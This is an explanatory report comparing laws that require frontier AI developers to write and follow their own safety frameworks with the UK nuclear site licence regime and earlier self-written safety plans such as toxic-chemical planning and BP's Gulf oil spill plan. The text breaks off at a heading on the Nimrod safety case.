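# Laws that require AI developers to write and follow their own safety frameworks, compared with the UK nuclear licensee's duty

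## Goal-setting rules and the safety frameworks developers write

Since 2025, California, New York and the European Union have adopted rules under which developers of the most capable AI models write and follow a frontier AI framework, a set of protocols for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. ("Frontier" is the industry's word for models at or near the limit of current capability.) California's rules are in Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), and New York's are in the RAISE Act. The EU's are in a Code of Practice, which offers companies one way to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act.

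Laws required companies to write their own safety rules long before large AI models existed. American meat packers and the operators of British nuclear sites both have to do this, but in the nuclear case a regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), judges whether the operator's rules are adequate. The main point of comparison is how far the AI laws provide for a similar judgement.

### Three kinds of rule

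Three kinds of rule could govern a restaurant kitchen. A prescriptive rule states what the owner must do, such as keep the refrigerator at or below five degrees, which an inspector can quickly check with a thermometer. A goal-setting rule requires a result but lets the owner choose the means. The food must be safe to eat, and the owner must be able to show that the kitchen's methods make it safe. A management-based rule requires the owner to plan for the risk and follow the plan, which means working out what could make customers ill, writing down the precautions and keeping records.

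People easily confuse goal-setting rules with management-based ones because both let the owner write the plan. The difference matters when the plan is inadequate. Suppose a restaurant's plan calls for one refrigerator check a month, the owner makes every check, and customers fall ill from spoiled chicken. Under a goal-setting rule, the owner has to answer for the plan itself because it did not achieve the result the law requires. Under a bare management-based rule, which requires a plan but does not state what it must achieve, the owner has complied. The bare rule lacks an external standard, meaning a test of the plan's sufficiency set by the law or a regulator rather than by the plan itself.

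The term "management-based regulation" comes from *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003), which sorts rules by the stage of a company's work at which the government intervenes. Management-based rules apply to the company's planning, technology-based rules (a prescriptive type) to its actions, and performance-based rules to its output. Performance-based rules are similar to goal-setting rules, but they work only where the regulator can measure the output, as with a cap on workers' exposure to a chemical. British goal-setting law also covers results that are hard to measure, and makes up for this by requiring the company to show that it has done enough.

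Real laws often mix the types. Regulations that the US Department of Agriculture issued in 1996 require meat and poultry firms to use a method called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points. The firm charts each stage of production, marks the points where it can remove or reduce a hazard, sets a limit for each point, decides how often to check it, and writes down what it will do when a check fails. The department does not approve the plan in advance, but it can later find the firm in violation if the plan falls short of the department's requirements or if the firm ships contaminated food. When Coglianese and Lazer wrote, the department also tested meat against its own limits for *E. coli* and *Salmonella*. The firm therefore writes its own plan but must also meet standards set by the department. By contrast, a Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals required firms to plan reductions but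 not to carry out the plans.

### Where goal-setting regulation came from

Modern goal-setting regulation in Britain goes back to a committee of inquiry into safety at work. Barbara Castle, the employment secretary, appointed it in May 1970, when about 1,000 people a year were dying at work. Its chairman was Lord Robens, the head of the National Coal Board. Ashton (2022) records in *Reflections on Robens* that the choice was and remains controversial because of Robens's conduct after the Aberfan disaster of 1966, in which a tip of colliery waste slid onto a Welsh village and its school.

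The committee's 1972 report, which Payne (2018) reproduced for Queensland legislators in *Questions on Notice from EESBC's public hearing*, first criticized the system for having "too much law". Nine groups of statutes had nearly 500 sets of subordinate regulations between them. Inspectors still had 1902 rules for making felt hats and 1921 rules for a lead process that no one used any more. A new factory regulation took five years on average to go from first draft to final text, and one took fifteen. Despite all this detail, factory inspectors who watched 140 construction sites for six months in 1966 could attribute only 50 of the 270 reportable accidents there to clear breaches of regulations.

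The committee wanted "a more effectively self-regulating system". It proposed a general duty on every employer to provide a safe system of work, with regulations that state objectives and leave the methods to separate codes, which officials could revise quickly. One of its models was the law on industrial fumes, which required factories to use "the best practicable means" of preventing them, while the chief inspector published the standards he would presume met that test. Companies had some freedom to choose their methods, but they did not decide alone what was good enough.

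The committee's own evidence was mixed. After detailed regulations for power presses came in during 1965, reported accidents at the machines fell from 503 in 1964 to 159 in 1971. The committee could not prove cause and effect, but it accepted the figures as strong evidence that prescriptive rules sometimes work. Ashton recounts that Britain's Trades Union Congress at first rejected replacing specific legal requirements with a general duty of care, and asked for more inspectors and higher fines. The committee gave little weight to that request.

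Parliament turned the main proposals into the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974. Under the Act an employer must protect its employees "so far as is reasonably practicable", which in UK law means reducing a risk until further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. In a prosecution the employer has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more. In the British Safety Council's *How Robens super charged the safety system*, Lawrence Waterman, who chairs the charity's campaigns committee, describes the change as a move from lists of regulations to "goal setting", in which employers should identify the risks they generate "and manage them effectively". Without the word "effectively", this would describe a purely management-based rule.

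A decade after Robens, the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed a version with more state control. In *Enforced Self-Regulation* (1982), he proposed that the government compel each company to write rules to fit its own circumstances. An agency would approve the rules or send them back as too lax, and citizens' groups could comment on the draft. The company would police itself through an independent compliance group. If management overruled the group, its director would commit a crime by failing to tell the agency. Breaking the company's rules would be against the law. The legislature would also set minimum standards that no company's rules could undercut.

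Braithwaite and the legal scholar Ian Ayres later built on the idea in their book *Responsive Regulation* (1992). *Regulatory Theory* points out that even in the 1982 article, the state keeps a central role in setting norms, monitoring and enforcement. Scholars of management-based regulation assume something similar. In *Using Public Law to Shape Private Organizations*, Coglianese and Nash describe a government that directs organisations to regulate themselves but keeps the power to oversee whether their internal management is adequate. A legislature can easily require companies to write plans without providing for that oversight.

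### How AI developers came to write frameworks

AI developers began writing safety frameworks before any law required them to. In September 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy ("scaling" refers to training models with ever more computing power). OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind in May 2024 with its Frontier Safety Framework. Later that month, at a government summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which had no legal force. They promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to define in them the level of risk they would treat as intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level.

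Lawmakers began to make the practice a duty the following year. The EU's Code of Practice appeared in July 2025, SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

The frameworks differ a good deal in wording and strictness, but most have the same four parts.

- Capability thresholds describe abilities at which a model becomes markedly more dangerous. A typical one is the ability to give someone with basic scientific training real help in making a biological weapon.
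- Evaluations are the tests by which the developer finds out whether a model has reached a threshold or is getting close. The framework usually lays down when the tests take place, for example before release.
- Mitigations are the safeguards that a threshold triggers. Some limit what users can get from the model, such as filters that block dangerous requests. Others protect the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, from theft.
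- Governance covers who inside the company decides that a model may go ahead, who can object, what the company tells outsiders, and how it may amend the framework.

Together, the parts of a framework make a conditional promise that if a model reaches a given threshold, the developer will have specified safeguards in place before going further. A meat packer's hazard plan works in much the same way, with limits, checks and corrective steps. But a government laboratory can count the bacteria in the meat and compare the result with a number the packer did not choose. A frontier developer usually picks the threshold, designs or selects the test, interprets the result and decides whether the safeguards are enough.

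### Why let the company write the rules

Much of the argument for goal-setting rules is that companies know more about their own risks than regulators do. Coglianese and Lazer observe that management-based rules leave decisions to the people who know most about the risks and how to control them. Braithwaite, drawing on interviews with more than 200 senior executives, describes an Australian drug plant where three inspectors from the American parent company came unannounced twice a year and stayed for over a week. The government sent one inspector for one day a year, and the staff knew when to expect him. A frontier AI developer probably has an even greater advantage over its regulator, since its staff can study a model for months before anyone outside knows it exists.

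Companies can also change their own rules faster than regulators can change general ones. In Braithwaite's example of a newly discovered industrial carcinogen, regulators may spend years drafting one rule for everybody, while companies that write their own rules can start tightening them at once. AI developers release new models several times a year, and a dangerous-capability test that distinguished between models of one generation may be useless for the next. A statute that fixed particular tests in 2023 would by now look rather outdated, like the felt hat regulations.

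Coglianese and Lazer also explain which problems suit management-based rules. Where a regulator can easily measure results, it can use performance-based rules. Where companies are alike and their technology is stable, it can require the best-known technique. Management-based rules make most sense where neither condition holds. Frontier AI fits this description well, because no one can count catastrophes that did not happen, and the technology keeps changing even though there are few developers and their methods are similar.

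The standard worry about letting a company write its own rules is that it also decides how strict they are. Coglianese and Lazer expect that companies will probably write plans that minimise their own costs if the regulator cannot evaluate the planning. Where a company's interests largely overlap with the public's, the law may only need to make the company plan. Coglianese and Lazer think the overlap is too small in perhaps most cases, and then the government has to check both the plan and whether the company carries it out. AI developers have strong reasons to avoid a disaster, but they would bear only part of the loss from one, and they gain from releasing a model before their rivals do.

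Braithwaite wrote that companies may be better able than governments to police themselves, but that this does not make them more willing, and that companies with voluntary programmes will commonly ignore advice that costs money beyond the short term. He admitted that he had no satisfactory answer to the objection that companies would draft their rules to evade the spirit of the law. He replied only that business finds ways round every system of control, and that short rules for a single company were probably no easier to evade than long ones for everybody. This was a guess, and he said that only evidence could settle it. Some of the later evidence is discouraging. Coglianese and Nash conclude in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* that the gains from management-based strategies are unlikely to be large or reliable enough to make them the mainstay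 of environmental protection.

Review by a regulator is the obvious remedy, but it requires money and expertise. Canada approves fish processors' hazard plans in advance, while the US Food and Drug Administration, with less money for the job, reviews them afterwards. For AI, a shortage of expertise is a better reason to forgo advance review than the volume of work, since there are few frontier developers. Government auditors reported in 2002 that US meat inspectors, though present in every plant, typically lacked the technical knowledge to assess the plants' hazard plans. An AI regulator would have to recruit its experts from the same small pool as the companies it supervises.

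### Five questions for any such law

Most statutes mix the three kinds of rule, so a label alone is a poor guide to how strict a law is. Five questions are more useful.

- Who sets the standard? The company's own document may be the only yardstick, or the law may add an external standard that the document has to meet.
- Who judges whether the company meets it? A regulator may approve the document in advance or inspect it later. An outside auditor may do the work instead, or the law may leave the judgement to the company.
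- Who controls changes? A duty to follow a framework is a loose one if the company can rewrite the framework as soon as it becomes inconvenient.
- Who can stop the activity? Some regulators can forbid a company to start or continue dangerous work. Others can only seek a penalty once something has gone wrong.
- What does the law punish? It may penalise a company for having no plan, for having a poor one, for breaking it, for lying about it, or for the harm that follows. Braithwaite wanted heavier penalties for having no rules than for breaking them, since otherwise a company could escape liability by writing nothing down.

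## The UK nuclear site licence and its duty to make adequate arrangements

No one may install or operate a nuclear reactor on a site in Great Britain without a nuclear site licence. Most other nuclear installations need one too, including plants that make reactor fuel and stores for used fuel. Parliament introduced licensing in the early 1960s, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) has run the system since 2014. A licence has no expiry date, and the company that holds it (the licensee) cannot transfer it to another company.

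The Nuclear Installations Act 1965 requires ONR to attach to each site licence the conditions it considers necessary or desirable for safety. Licences typically carry the same 36 conditions, which the industry refers to by number, such as LC14 or LC22. ONR's *Licence condition handbook* (2017) gives the full text, and *Licensing nuclear installations* (2026), its guide for licence applicants, uses the same titles. A few are prescriptive. LC5, for instance, requires the licensee to keep a record of each consignment of nuclear material, normally for 30 years, or for 50 if the material goes missing. But ONR describes most of the conditions as goal-setting.

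A company must show it can meet the conditions before it gets a licence. By the time it applies, it must have written its procedures for eight "building block" conditions, which cover matters such as training, safety documents and staffing. It can write the rest later, as long as each set is ready before the work it governs begins. ONR may also ask for "shadow working", in which the applicant follows its own procedures as if it already held the licence, and ONR watches how well they work.

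### The pattern that runs through the conditions

About twenty of the conditions follow the same pattern. The shortest of these, LC10, requires the licensee to "make and implement adequate arrangements" for training everyone on the site whose work may affect safety. If ONR specifies any part of the arrangements, the licensee must submit that part for approval and, once it is approved, may not alter it unless ONR approves the change.

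The word "adequate" makes this a goal-setting rule, so a licensee can break LC10 by following a poor training scheme exactly or by ignoring a good one.

ONR chooses which parts of the arrangements need its approval, and the licensee can revise the rest without asking. The unapproved parts must still be adequate, and inspectors can still examine them. Approval burdens both ONR and the licensee, because every improvement to an approved document needs ONR's agreement, so it makes sense to reserve it for the parts that matter most.

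The conditions give ONR six formal powers, all of which it has to exercise in writing.

| Power | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Names the documents, stages or activities that ONR wants to control | Which operating limits the licensee must submit (LC23) |
| Approval | Freezes a document until ONR approves a change | Procedures for producing safety cases (LC14) |
| Consent | Lets the licensee go past a hold point | Starting to operate a new plant (LC21) |
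| Direction | Orders the licensee to do something or to stop | Shutting down a process (LC31) |
| Agreement | Allows an exception | A longer gap between maintenance checks (LC28) |
| Notification | Tells the licensee of a decision or demand | That a supervisor is unfit for the role (LC12) |

ONR can later modify or withdraw an approval, a direction or a consent.

### Safety cases and operating limits

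LC14 requires adequate arrangements for producing and assessing safety cases at every phase of an installation's life, from design to decommissioning. LC23 requires the licensee to produce an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety. The safety case must demonstrate that the operation is safe and identify the limits and conditions that keep it so. These limits and conditions are called operating rules, and the licensee must keep within them "at all times".

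Suppose a licensee stores used reactor fuel under water in a cooling pond. Its safety case shows that the fuel will stay intact as long as the water stays below a certain temperature and above a certain depth. Both limits become operating rules. Under LC24 the licensee also writes instructions, which might tell staff to read the gauges every hour and start a standby pump if the water gets too warm.

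ONR's *LC 23* (2024), a guide for its inspectors, calls for operating rules that leave no doubt about whether someone has broken them. Operators should be able to measure or observe whatever a rule limits. If they cannot, the safety case has to show how something they can measure stands in for it. Operating rules may also cover staffing levels and the availability of equipment such as pumps and batteries. ONR accepts that "at all times" may in some cases mean a check once a shift.

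ONR can require the licensee to put its most important operating rules before its own safety committee, or can approve them itself, after which the licensee cannot change them without ONR's approval. ONR can also agree to suspend an approved rule temporarily if circumstances make that necessary.

LC23 also requires the person supervising an operation to tell the licensee at once if they notice anything that suggests it may be unsafe. The licensee must then act, investigate and keep a record. ONR tells its inspectors that this duty extends to any safety concern, including a worry that the safety case itself is inadequate, so staff may have something to report even when they are keeping within every limit.

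Safety cases become outdated as equipment wears out and knowledge improves. LC15 requires the licensee to make arrangements for reviewing them periodically, and the typical interval in ONR's guidance is ten years. ONR can also direct the licensee to review particular matters by a set date and report the results.

The licensee can change a safety case (its argument that the plant is safe) between reviews, but the same controls apply as for physical changes to the plant. LC1, which defines the terms in the other conditions, counts any alteration to a safety case as a "modification", just like an alteration to a pump or a building.

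### Staged work and the power to stop it

Four conditions deal with change on the site. LC19 covers building new plant and LC20 covers changes to its design during construction. LC21 covers commissioning, when the licensee brings new or altered plant into use and tests it. LC22 covers modifications to existing plant and experiments on it.

All four require the licensee to divide the work into stages where appropriate and to provide documents that justify its safety. ONR can then specify hold points, where the licensee may not start the work or move to the next stage without ONR's consent. For a new reactor, these typically include pouring the first concrete that matters for nuclear safety, bringing fuel onto the site, and first criticality, when the reactor begins to sustain a chain reaction. At each one, the licensee submits a safety case or similar evidence, and ONR gives permission if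 it finds the evidence adequate.

LC21 also bars the licensee from operating a new plant, except to commission it, until the licensee has completed the appropriate tests and considered the results and an up-to-date safety case. This applies whether or not ONR sets a hold point.

Under LC19 and LC22, ONR can also direct the licensee to halt construction, a modification or an experiment that is already under way. LC31 is broader and requires the licensee, if ONR directs it to, to shut down "any plant, operation or process on the site" within the period ONR sets. The licensee may not start it up again without ONR's consent. The condition lists no grounds for such a direction, and its wording does not require ONR to show first that the licensee has broken a rule.

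### Staff, money and the safety committee

LC12 requires the licensee to make arrangements to ensure that only "suitably qualified and experienced persons" do work that may affect safety. In appropriate cases the licensee must also appoint "duly authorised persons" to control and supervise operations. If ONR thinks a duly authorised person is unfit and notifies the licensee, that person cannot continue in the role.

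LC36 requires the licensee to maintain adequate financial and human resources to operate the site safely. It also covers reorganisations, so a licensee that wants to cut a maintenance team or merge two departments must first classify the change by its importance for safety and justify it in writing. ONR can order the licensee to halt the change. Contractors may do much of the work on a site, but ONR expects the licensee to keep enough expertise of its own to specify the work, supervise it and judge the result.

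LC13 is unusually prescriptive. It requires a nuclear safety committee of at least seven members, one or more of them independent of the licensee's operation. At least five members must attend each meeting, including an independent one. ONR approves the committee's terms of reference and can object to any member, who then has to leave. Within 14 days of a meeting, the licensee must send ONR a full record of what the committee discussed and advised.

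The committee can only advise, but if the licensee intends to reject any of its advice, even in part, it must notify ONR as soon as practicable and give its reasons. As with the compliance directors that Braithwaite proposed, management makes the final decision but must report the disagreement to the regulator.

### Who decides what is adequate

No licence condition defines "adequate". ONR's inspectors decide day to day what is adequate, using published guides to the conditions. ONR's guide to LC23 sets out three levels. "Below standard" means that the licensee has not applied the licence or the safety case rigorously enough. "Good practice" is adequate, and ONR expects it of high-hazard sites. "Best practice" is more than adequate, and is something to aim for. An adequate arrangement is therefore roughly what a good operator would have in place.

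ONR does not treat the guides as binding. It tells inspectors to use discretion, experience and judgement, and not to dictate where a licensee puts a particular provision in its documents, as long as the arrangements as a whole are adequate.

Inspectors also compare the licensee's methods with what ONR calls "relevant good practice". This includes approved codes of practice, ONR's own assessment principles and technical guides, and reference levels that the Western European Nuclear Regulators Association agreed from international standards. The external standard for a British nuclear site is therefore spread over many documents, most of which regulators can update without a new Act of Parliament. This standard is less certain than a fixed limit, since two inspectors may judge the same arrangements differently.

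The licensee's underlying duty, under the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, is to reduce risks so far as is reasonably practicable. This means taking a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove, a test that comes from the Court of Appeal's decision in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949). The court counted time and trouble as costs, as well as money. If a licensee values the harm that an extra valve would prevent at £1 million, it would normally have to fit a valve costing £1.2 million, but not one costing £50 million. Between those figures the answer is a matter of judgement. In the Supreme Court case *Baker v Quantum Clothing* (2011), Lord Mance doubted that the disproportion has to be gross.

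The courts become involved mainly through judicial review and prosecution. A company that ONR refuses a licence has no statutory right of appeal. It can ask ONR to review how it reached the decision, or apply for judicial review, in which a judge considers whether ONR acted lawfully but does not reassess the safety of the site. If ONR prosecutes a licensee, the court decides whether the licensee broke the law, and the licensee can challenge ONR's opinion that its arrangements were inadequate, as it can any other evidence.

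### The burden of proof and the penalties

Section 40 of the 1974 Act requires a defendant to prove it could not reasonably have done more. It applies to duties to do something so far as is practicable or reasonably practicable, or to use the best practicable means. The prosecution must first show that the defendant did not achieve the required result.

The general duties in the 1974 Act apply on nuclear sites as they do elsewhere, so section 40 covers prosecutions for breaching them. It does not apply to the licence conditions in the same way, because the licensing provisions of the 1965 Act now fall under a separate enforcement scheme in the Energy Act 2013. Most of the conditions also use "adequate", and only a few, such as LC34 on leaks, use "so far as is reasonably practicable". A prosecutor who alleges inadequate arrangements would therefore have to prove, under the ordinary criminal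 rule, that they were inadequate.

Breaking a licence condition is a crime. In the Crown Court, a company faces an unlimited fine, and an individual can go to prison for up to two years. Directors and managers may also be liable for a health and safety offence if they consented to it or their neglect caused it, and a court can disqualify them from running companies.

ONR does not need to go to court to refuse consent at a hold point, direct a shutdown, or revoke the licence. A few months without permission to operate may well cost a power station's owner more than a fine.

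### A modification from classification to consent

An invented example shows how the conditions work together. Suppose the licensee with the cooling pond wants to install a programmable controller in place of the old electrical relays that start its standby pumps, because the relays are wearing out and spare parts are hard to find. The steps follow the April 2026 edition of *LC22*, ONR's guide for inspectors, which quotes the condition in substantially the same words as the 2017 handbook.

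The engineers first check whether LC22 applies. It does, because LC1 defines a modification to include replacements and repairs, and ONR expects licensees to treat changes to safety-related software the same way. LC22 would still apply if they called the job routine maintenance.

They then classify it. ONR suggests four categories.

- Category 1 (or A) covers changes that could greatly increase radiological risk if someone designed or carried them out badly. One sign is a potential dose above 5 millisieverts off the site, roughly what an average person in Britain receives from all sources in two years.
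- Category 2 (or B) covers changes that could cause a significant hazard on the site but little outside it.
- Category 3 (or C) covers minor changes that could not significantly increase the risk.
- Category 4 (or D) covers changes that could not affect nuclear safety at all.

The job belongs in Category 1 because ONR tells inspectors to check that licensees classify by unmitigated consequence, which means assuming that no safety system works and no one intervenes. On that assumption, a controller that never starts the pumps could let the pond boil dry and release radioactive material beyond the site fence. An operator would probably notice the warm water and start a pump by hand, but the engineers can't count on that when they choose the category.

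The next step is the safety justification. The engineers have to consider how the new controller could fail, whether one software fault could disable all the pumps at once, and whether the installation could damage anything nearby. They also have to consider the operators, who will use unfamiliar displays, and any other safety case that relies on the pond. The licensee's design authority, the group responsible for understanding the plant's design, reviews the proposal. Someone independent then assesses it, and the nuclear safety committee considers it.

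In the first stage of the plan, the team will install the controller alongside the relays and test it without connecting it to the pumps. It will then connect one pump, run it for a month, and connect the rest. ONR specifies that the licensee needs ONR's consent before connecting the first pump. The licensee must allow enough time for ONR's assessment, which starts only after the licensee has finished its own reviews.

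If ONR's specialists find, for example, that the tests did not cover a power cut, ONR can withhold consent until the licensee has done the missing test. If the specialists are satisfied, ONR gives its consent and the work proceeds. If something goes wrong later, ONR can direct the licensee to halt, and the licensee would need a fresh consent to resume. The licensee should preferably update its operating instructions, maintenance schedule, drawings and training before the pond returns to normal use. It then formally closes the job.

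The licensee would assess and approve a Category 3 job internally, and ONR would not normally look at it. The licensee's own classification therefore largely determines how much attention a change gets, which gives it an obvious reason to classify low. To guard against this, ONR can approve the classification scheme and freeze it. Its inspectors also sample current modifications to check their categories, and look for large changes that the licensee has split into small ones. But samples will miss some cases, and ONR observes that inadequate internal challenge has contributed to major accidents.

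### The prosecution of Sellafield Ltd

Sellafield, in Cumbria, holds more radioactive waste than any other nuclear site in the world. In October 2024 a London court fined the state-owned company that runs it £332,500 over its cyber security and ordered it to pay costs of about £53,000. ONR's *Sellafield Ltd fined £332,500 for cyber security shortfalls* (2024) reports that the company had pleaded guilty to three offences of failing to comply with its own approved security plan. It had not adequately protected sensitive nuclear information on its network, and it had not arranged annual checks by an authorised tester of either its information technology or the systems that run its plant.

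The charges came under the Nuclear Industries Security Regulations 2003, not the licence conditions. The regulations are structured similarly. The company writes a security plan, ONR approves it, and departing from it is an offence. ONR will not grant a site licence until an approved security plan is in place. Martin reports in *Sellafield, UK's largest nuclear site, fined £330,000 for cybersecurity failings* that this was the first case ONR had brought under the regulations.

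The case shows how an approved plan can help a prosecutor. The company had not arranged the annual checks it had committed to in the plan, so for two of the charges ONR did not need to argue about what good cyber security requires.

The case is less reassuring about supervision. The failings lasted four years, and ONR said the company had long known about them and had not responded effectively to its interventions. Martin reports that the company had assured ONR that the annual checks had taken place. There was no evidence that anyone had exploited the weaknesses, but an ONR inspector noted in 2023 that recovery from a successful ransomware attack could take up to 18 months. The judge put the company's culpability at the high end of medium. NucNet reports that he took the guilty plea and the company's public funding into account when he set the fine. A fine on a state-owned company comes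 largely out of public money, so its deterrent effect is probably small.

### The criticism that the system costs too much

In 2025 the British government asked a taskforce led by the economist John Fingleton, a former head of the Office of Fair Trading, to review nuclear regulation. The taskforce made 47 recommendations that November. World Nuclear News' *Radical reforms needed to UK nuclear regulation, says taskforce* quotes its finding of a "systemic failure within the regulatory framework", which it blamed jointly on regulators, government and industry. It thought the system had made Britain one of the most expensive places in the world to build nuclear power stations. e-mc2.gr's *UK 'most expensive place' to build nuclear power, review finds* quotes its complaint of "conservative and costly decisions not proportionate to the actual risk being managed".

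This is a serious criticism of a system built on judgement. An inspector who asks for one more analysis doesn't pay for it but will get the blame if an accident follows, while the licensee has little to gain from arguing with the body whose consent it needs. Licensees also pay for ONR's work, so ONR's budget limits its demands less than it would if the money came from taxes. "Adequate" can therefore come to mean whatever will satisfy the most cautious person involved. The government's announcement of its reforms, *Overhaul of nuclear system to speed up building and cut costs*, repeats the taskforce's finding that the system favoured process over safe outcomes, the fault that the Robens committee had hoped to correct.

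The taskforce reviewed civil and defence regulation as a whole, not only the licence conditions, and its recommendations extend to environmental rules. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the cost comes from the duty to make adequate arrangements and how much from the number of bodies a developer has to satisfy. The taskforce also found that Britain has a strong safety culture. One recommendation, on a more proportionate approach to risk, would directly affect the "reasonably practicable" standard. Nail (2025), in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*, thinks it matters well beyond the nuclear industry.

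After the taskforce published its interim report in August 2025, a coalition of 25 civil society groups warned that cutting nuclear safety regulation was dangerous and complained that the proposals lacked "credibility and rigour".

The government accepted all 47 of the taskforce's recommendations in principle and published its full response in March 2026. The energy minister told Parliament that the government agreed the system was "fragmented, slow, and overly cautious", and promised to make it faster while keeping high standards of safety (Shanks, 2026, *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*). The government set itself a deadline of December 2027 (*Chancellor letter to nuclear regulators and industry*, 2026). Its plans include a new Commission for Nuclear Regulation.

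ONR did not dispute the criticism in public. Its chief executive, Mike Finnerty, welcomed the government's plan in ONR's *Taskforce update* (2026) and described ONR as an "enabling regulator". In his foreword to the April 2026 licensing guide, he wrote that the taskforce had identified areas where ONR could become more efficient. The guide keeps the 36 conditions but warns applicants that the government's response may significantly change how ONR regulates new nuclear projects.

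## Earlier laws that required companies to write their own safety plans

Few regulators examine companies' own plans as closely as ONR does. Under many other laws, a company files its plan and hears nothing more unless something goes wrong. The best measurements of what such plans achieve come from factories that release toxic chemicals, because researchers can total the releases each year. For rare disasters, most of the evidence comes from inquiries into plans that failed.

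### Toxic chemicals in fourteen American states

In the 1990s, fourteen US states adopted laws that required factories to plan how to reduce toxic chemicals. The states did not prescribe the equipment or the amount of the reduction, so the laws were almost purely management-based rules. In Massachusetts, a state-certified planner had to sign the plan, but it stayed at the factory and officials received only a summary.

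Some states announced statewide targets for cutting toxic releases and hazardous waste by 30 to 80 per cent from a base year. Bui and Kapon (2011), in *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior*, point out that no one faced a penalty for missing them. Many states did enforce the paperwork, through filing fees and penalties for failing to report releases.

In *Are management-based regulations effective?* (2007), Lori Bennear, an economist at Duke University, tested whether the planning laws made any difference. She used the Toxics Release Inventory, a public federal database to which factories report the listed chemicals they release each year, to follow just over 31,000 manufacturing plants in states with and without planning laws. She compared how much each plant's releases changed, so a plant that started out dirtier did not count against its state's law. She also looked at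 whether plants did more to prevent pollution at its source and whether they reported fewer chemicals.

Plants under the planning laws cut their releases by more than comparable plants did and were more likely to take steps to prevent pollution at its source. Coglianese and Nash put the difference in releases at nearly 60,000 pounds (about 27 tonnes). For comparison, Bui and Kapon studied a wider group of state programmes, which included technical advice, grants and awards, at nearly 6,500 factories from 1988 to 2003. They found that the programmes cut an average factory's annual releases by 11 to 15 per cent.

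The figures come from factories' reports, and a factory has to report a chemical only if it handles more than a set amount in a year. If the threshold for a solvent is 10,000 pounds, for example, a factory that cuts its use from 10,500 pounds to 9,900 no longer has to report, so its recorded releases fall to zero although it still releases nearly as much as before. Bennear (2008), in *What do we really know?*, used Massachusetts data to estimate this distortion. An earlier report on the project, *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure* (Stavins and Miller, 2004), estimated that it could account for up to 40 per cent of the state's recorded decline. Thresholds apply in every state, so they would not by themselves create a gap between states with and without planning laws. They could still widen the gap, because a factory that drops below the threshold in a planning state may also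 escape the duty to plan.

States also chose whether to pass these laws. If the ones that did were already putting more pressure on their factories, or had industries that were cleaning up faster anyway, Bennear's comparison would overstate the effect of planning. She also measured pollution by weight, so a pound of a mild irritant counted as much as a pound of a carcinogen.

It is less clear how long these gains last. A factory probably finds the cheapest savings in its first plan, which would make the benefit fade. But some participants at the Harvard conference that Coglianese and Nash summarise thought information from better management would take time to reach the engineers, so the largest improvements might not come until the company next designed a product or production process.

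Coglianese and Nash compare Bennear's study with three others. In a survey of 3,200 manufacturing facilities, those whose customers had made them adopt a formal environmental management system reported better results on energy, recycling and spills, but not on other measures. About 300 metal-finishing firms joined a voluntary federal programme in 1998, but many of their improvements predated the programme. A federal campaign to clean up Boston's Charles River improved the water, but largely because it led to more inspections and enforcement. Coglianese and Nash conclude that the effects of such strategies range "from clearly positive to marginal to nonexistent". The four schemes differ too much for their results to be averaged, and only Bennear's study concerned a law that required companies to plan.

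### Oil-spill plans in the Gulf of Mexico

The American rules on offshore oil spills were much stricter on paper. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in 1989, Congress required offshore operators to plan for a worst-case spill and submit their plans for federal approval. The law also set an external standard by requiring each plan to provide for a response "to the maximum extent practicable". The Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the Interior Department, approved the plans for the Gulf of Mexico.

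BP last revised its *Regional Oil Spill Response Plan* (2009) for the Gulf on 30 June 2009, and the cover page gives June 2011 as the date of the next review. On 20 April 2010 BP's Macondo well blew out beneath the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon. Eleven workers died, and oil leaked into the Gulf for almost three months.

People then began to read the plan, which ran to 582 pages, with another 52 for the site itself. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *BP's gulf oil spill response plan lists the walrus*, BP had named a professor who died in 2005 as its national wildlife expert. The plan gave wrong telephone numbers for several marine biologists and disconnected ones for the offices that deal with stranded animals in Louisiana and Florida. Its list of sensitive wildlife included walruses, sea otters, sea lions and seals, none of which live near the Gulf. BP first issued the plan in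 December 2000, so some of the contacts may have been correct at first and later revisions never corrected them.

Errors like these are embarrassing, but a spill crew could probably work around them. In *Did Anyone Actually Read BP's Oil Spill Response Plan?*, the campaign group Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility made the more serious complaint that the plan contained nothing on how to deal with a blowout in deep water. The group inferred that no regulator had seriously read the plan. That inference is reasonable, although a hurried official could have read the plan and approved it anyway.

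The National Oil Spill Commission, which President Obama appointed to investigate the disaster, published its conclusions in its *Final Report* (2011). ISHN's *Another oil spill disaster likely without reforms, says commission* quotes its finding that "companies did not possess the response capabilities they claimed". The commission thought a massive deepwater spill had been foreseeable, yet neither the industry nor the government was ready to contain a well at that depth. It blamed weak oversight partly on the MMS budget for leasing, environmental protection and oversight, which had fallen or barely grown over twenty years while deepwater drilling in the Gulf expanded dramatically.

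The Center for Progressive Reform says ExxonMobil, Chevron, ConocoPhillips and Shell had filed plans nearly identical to BP's, including the references to walruses. At a hearing, Representative Ed Markey told the companies' chief executives, "The only technology you seem to be relying on is the Xerox machine." Companies that drill in the same sea can sensibly share some text, such as a list of local wildlife, but a plan that would suit Shell and Chevron equally well contains little of the inside knowledge that justifies letting a company write its own.

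In practice, the government enforced a duty to have an approved plan, but it approved plans that no one could have carried out. Such approval may be worse than none, because local officials, investors and the company's own managers can reasonably assume that an expert has checked an approved plan. The plan covered only the response, so a better one would not have prevented the blowout, but it might have shortened the leak.

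### The safety case for the Nimrod

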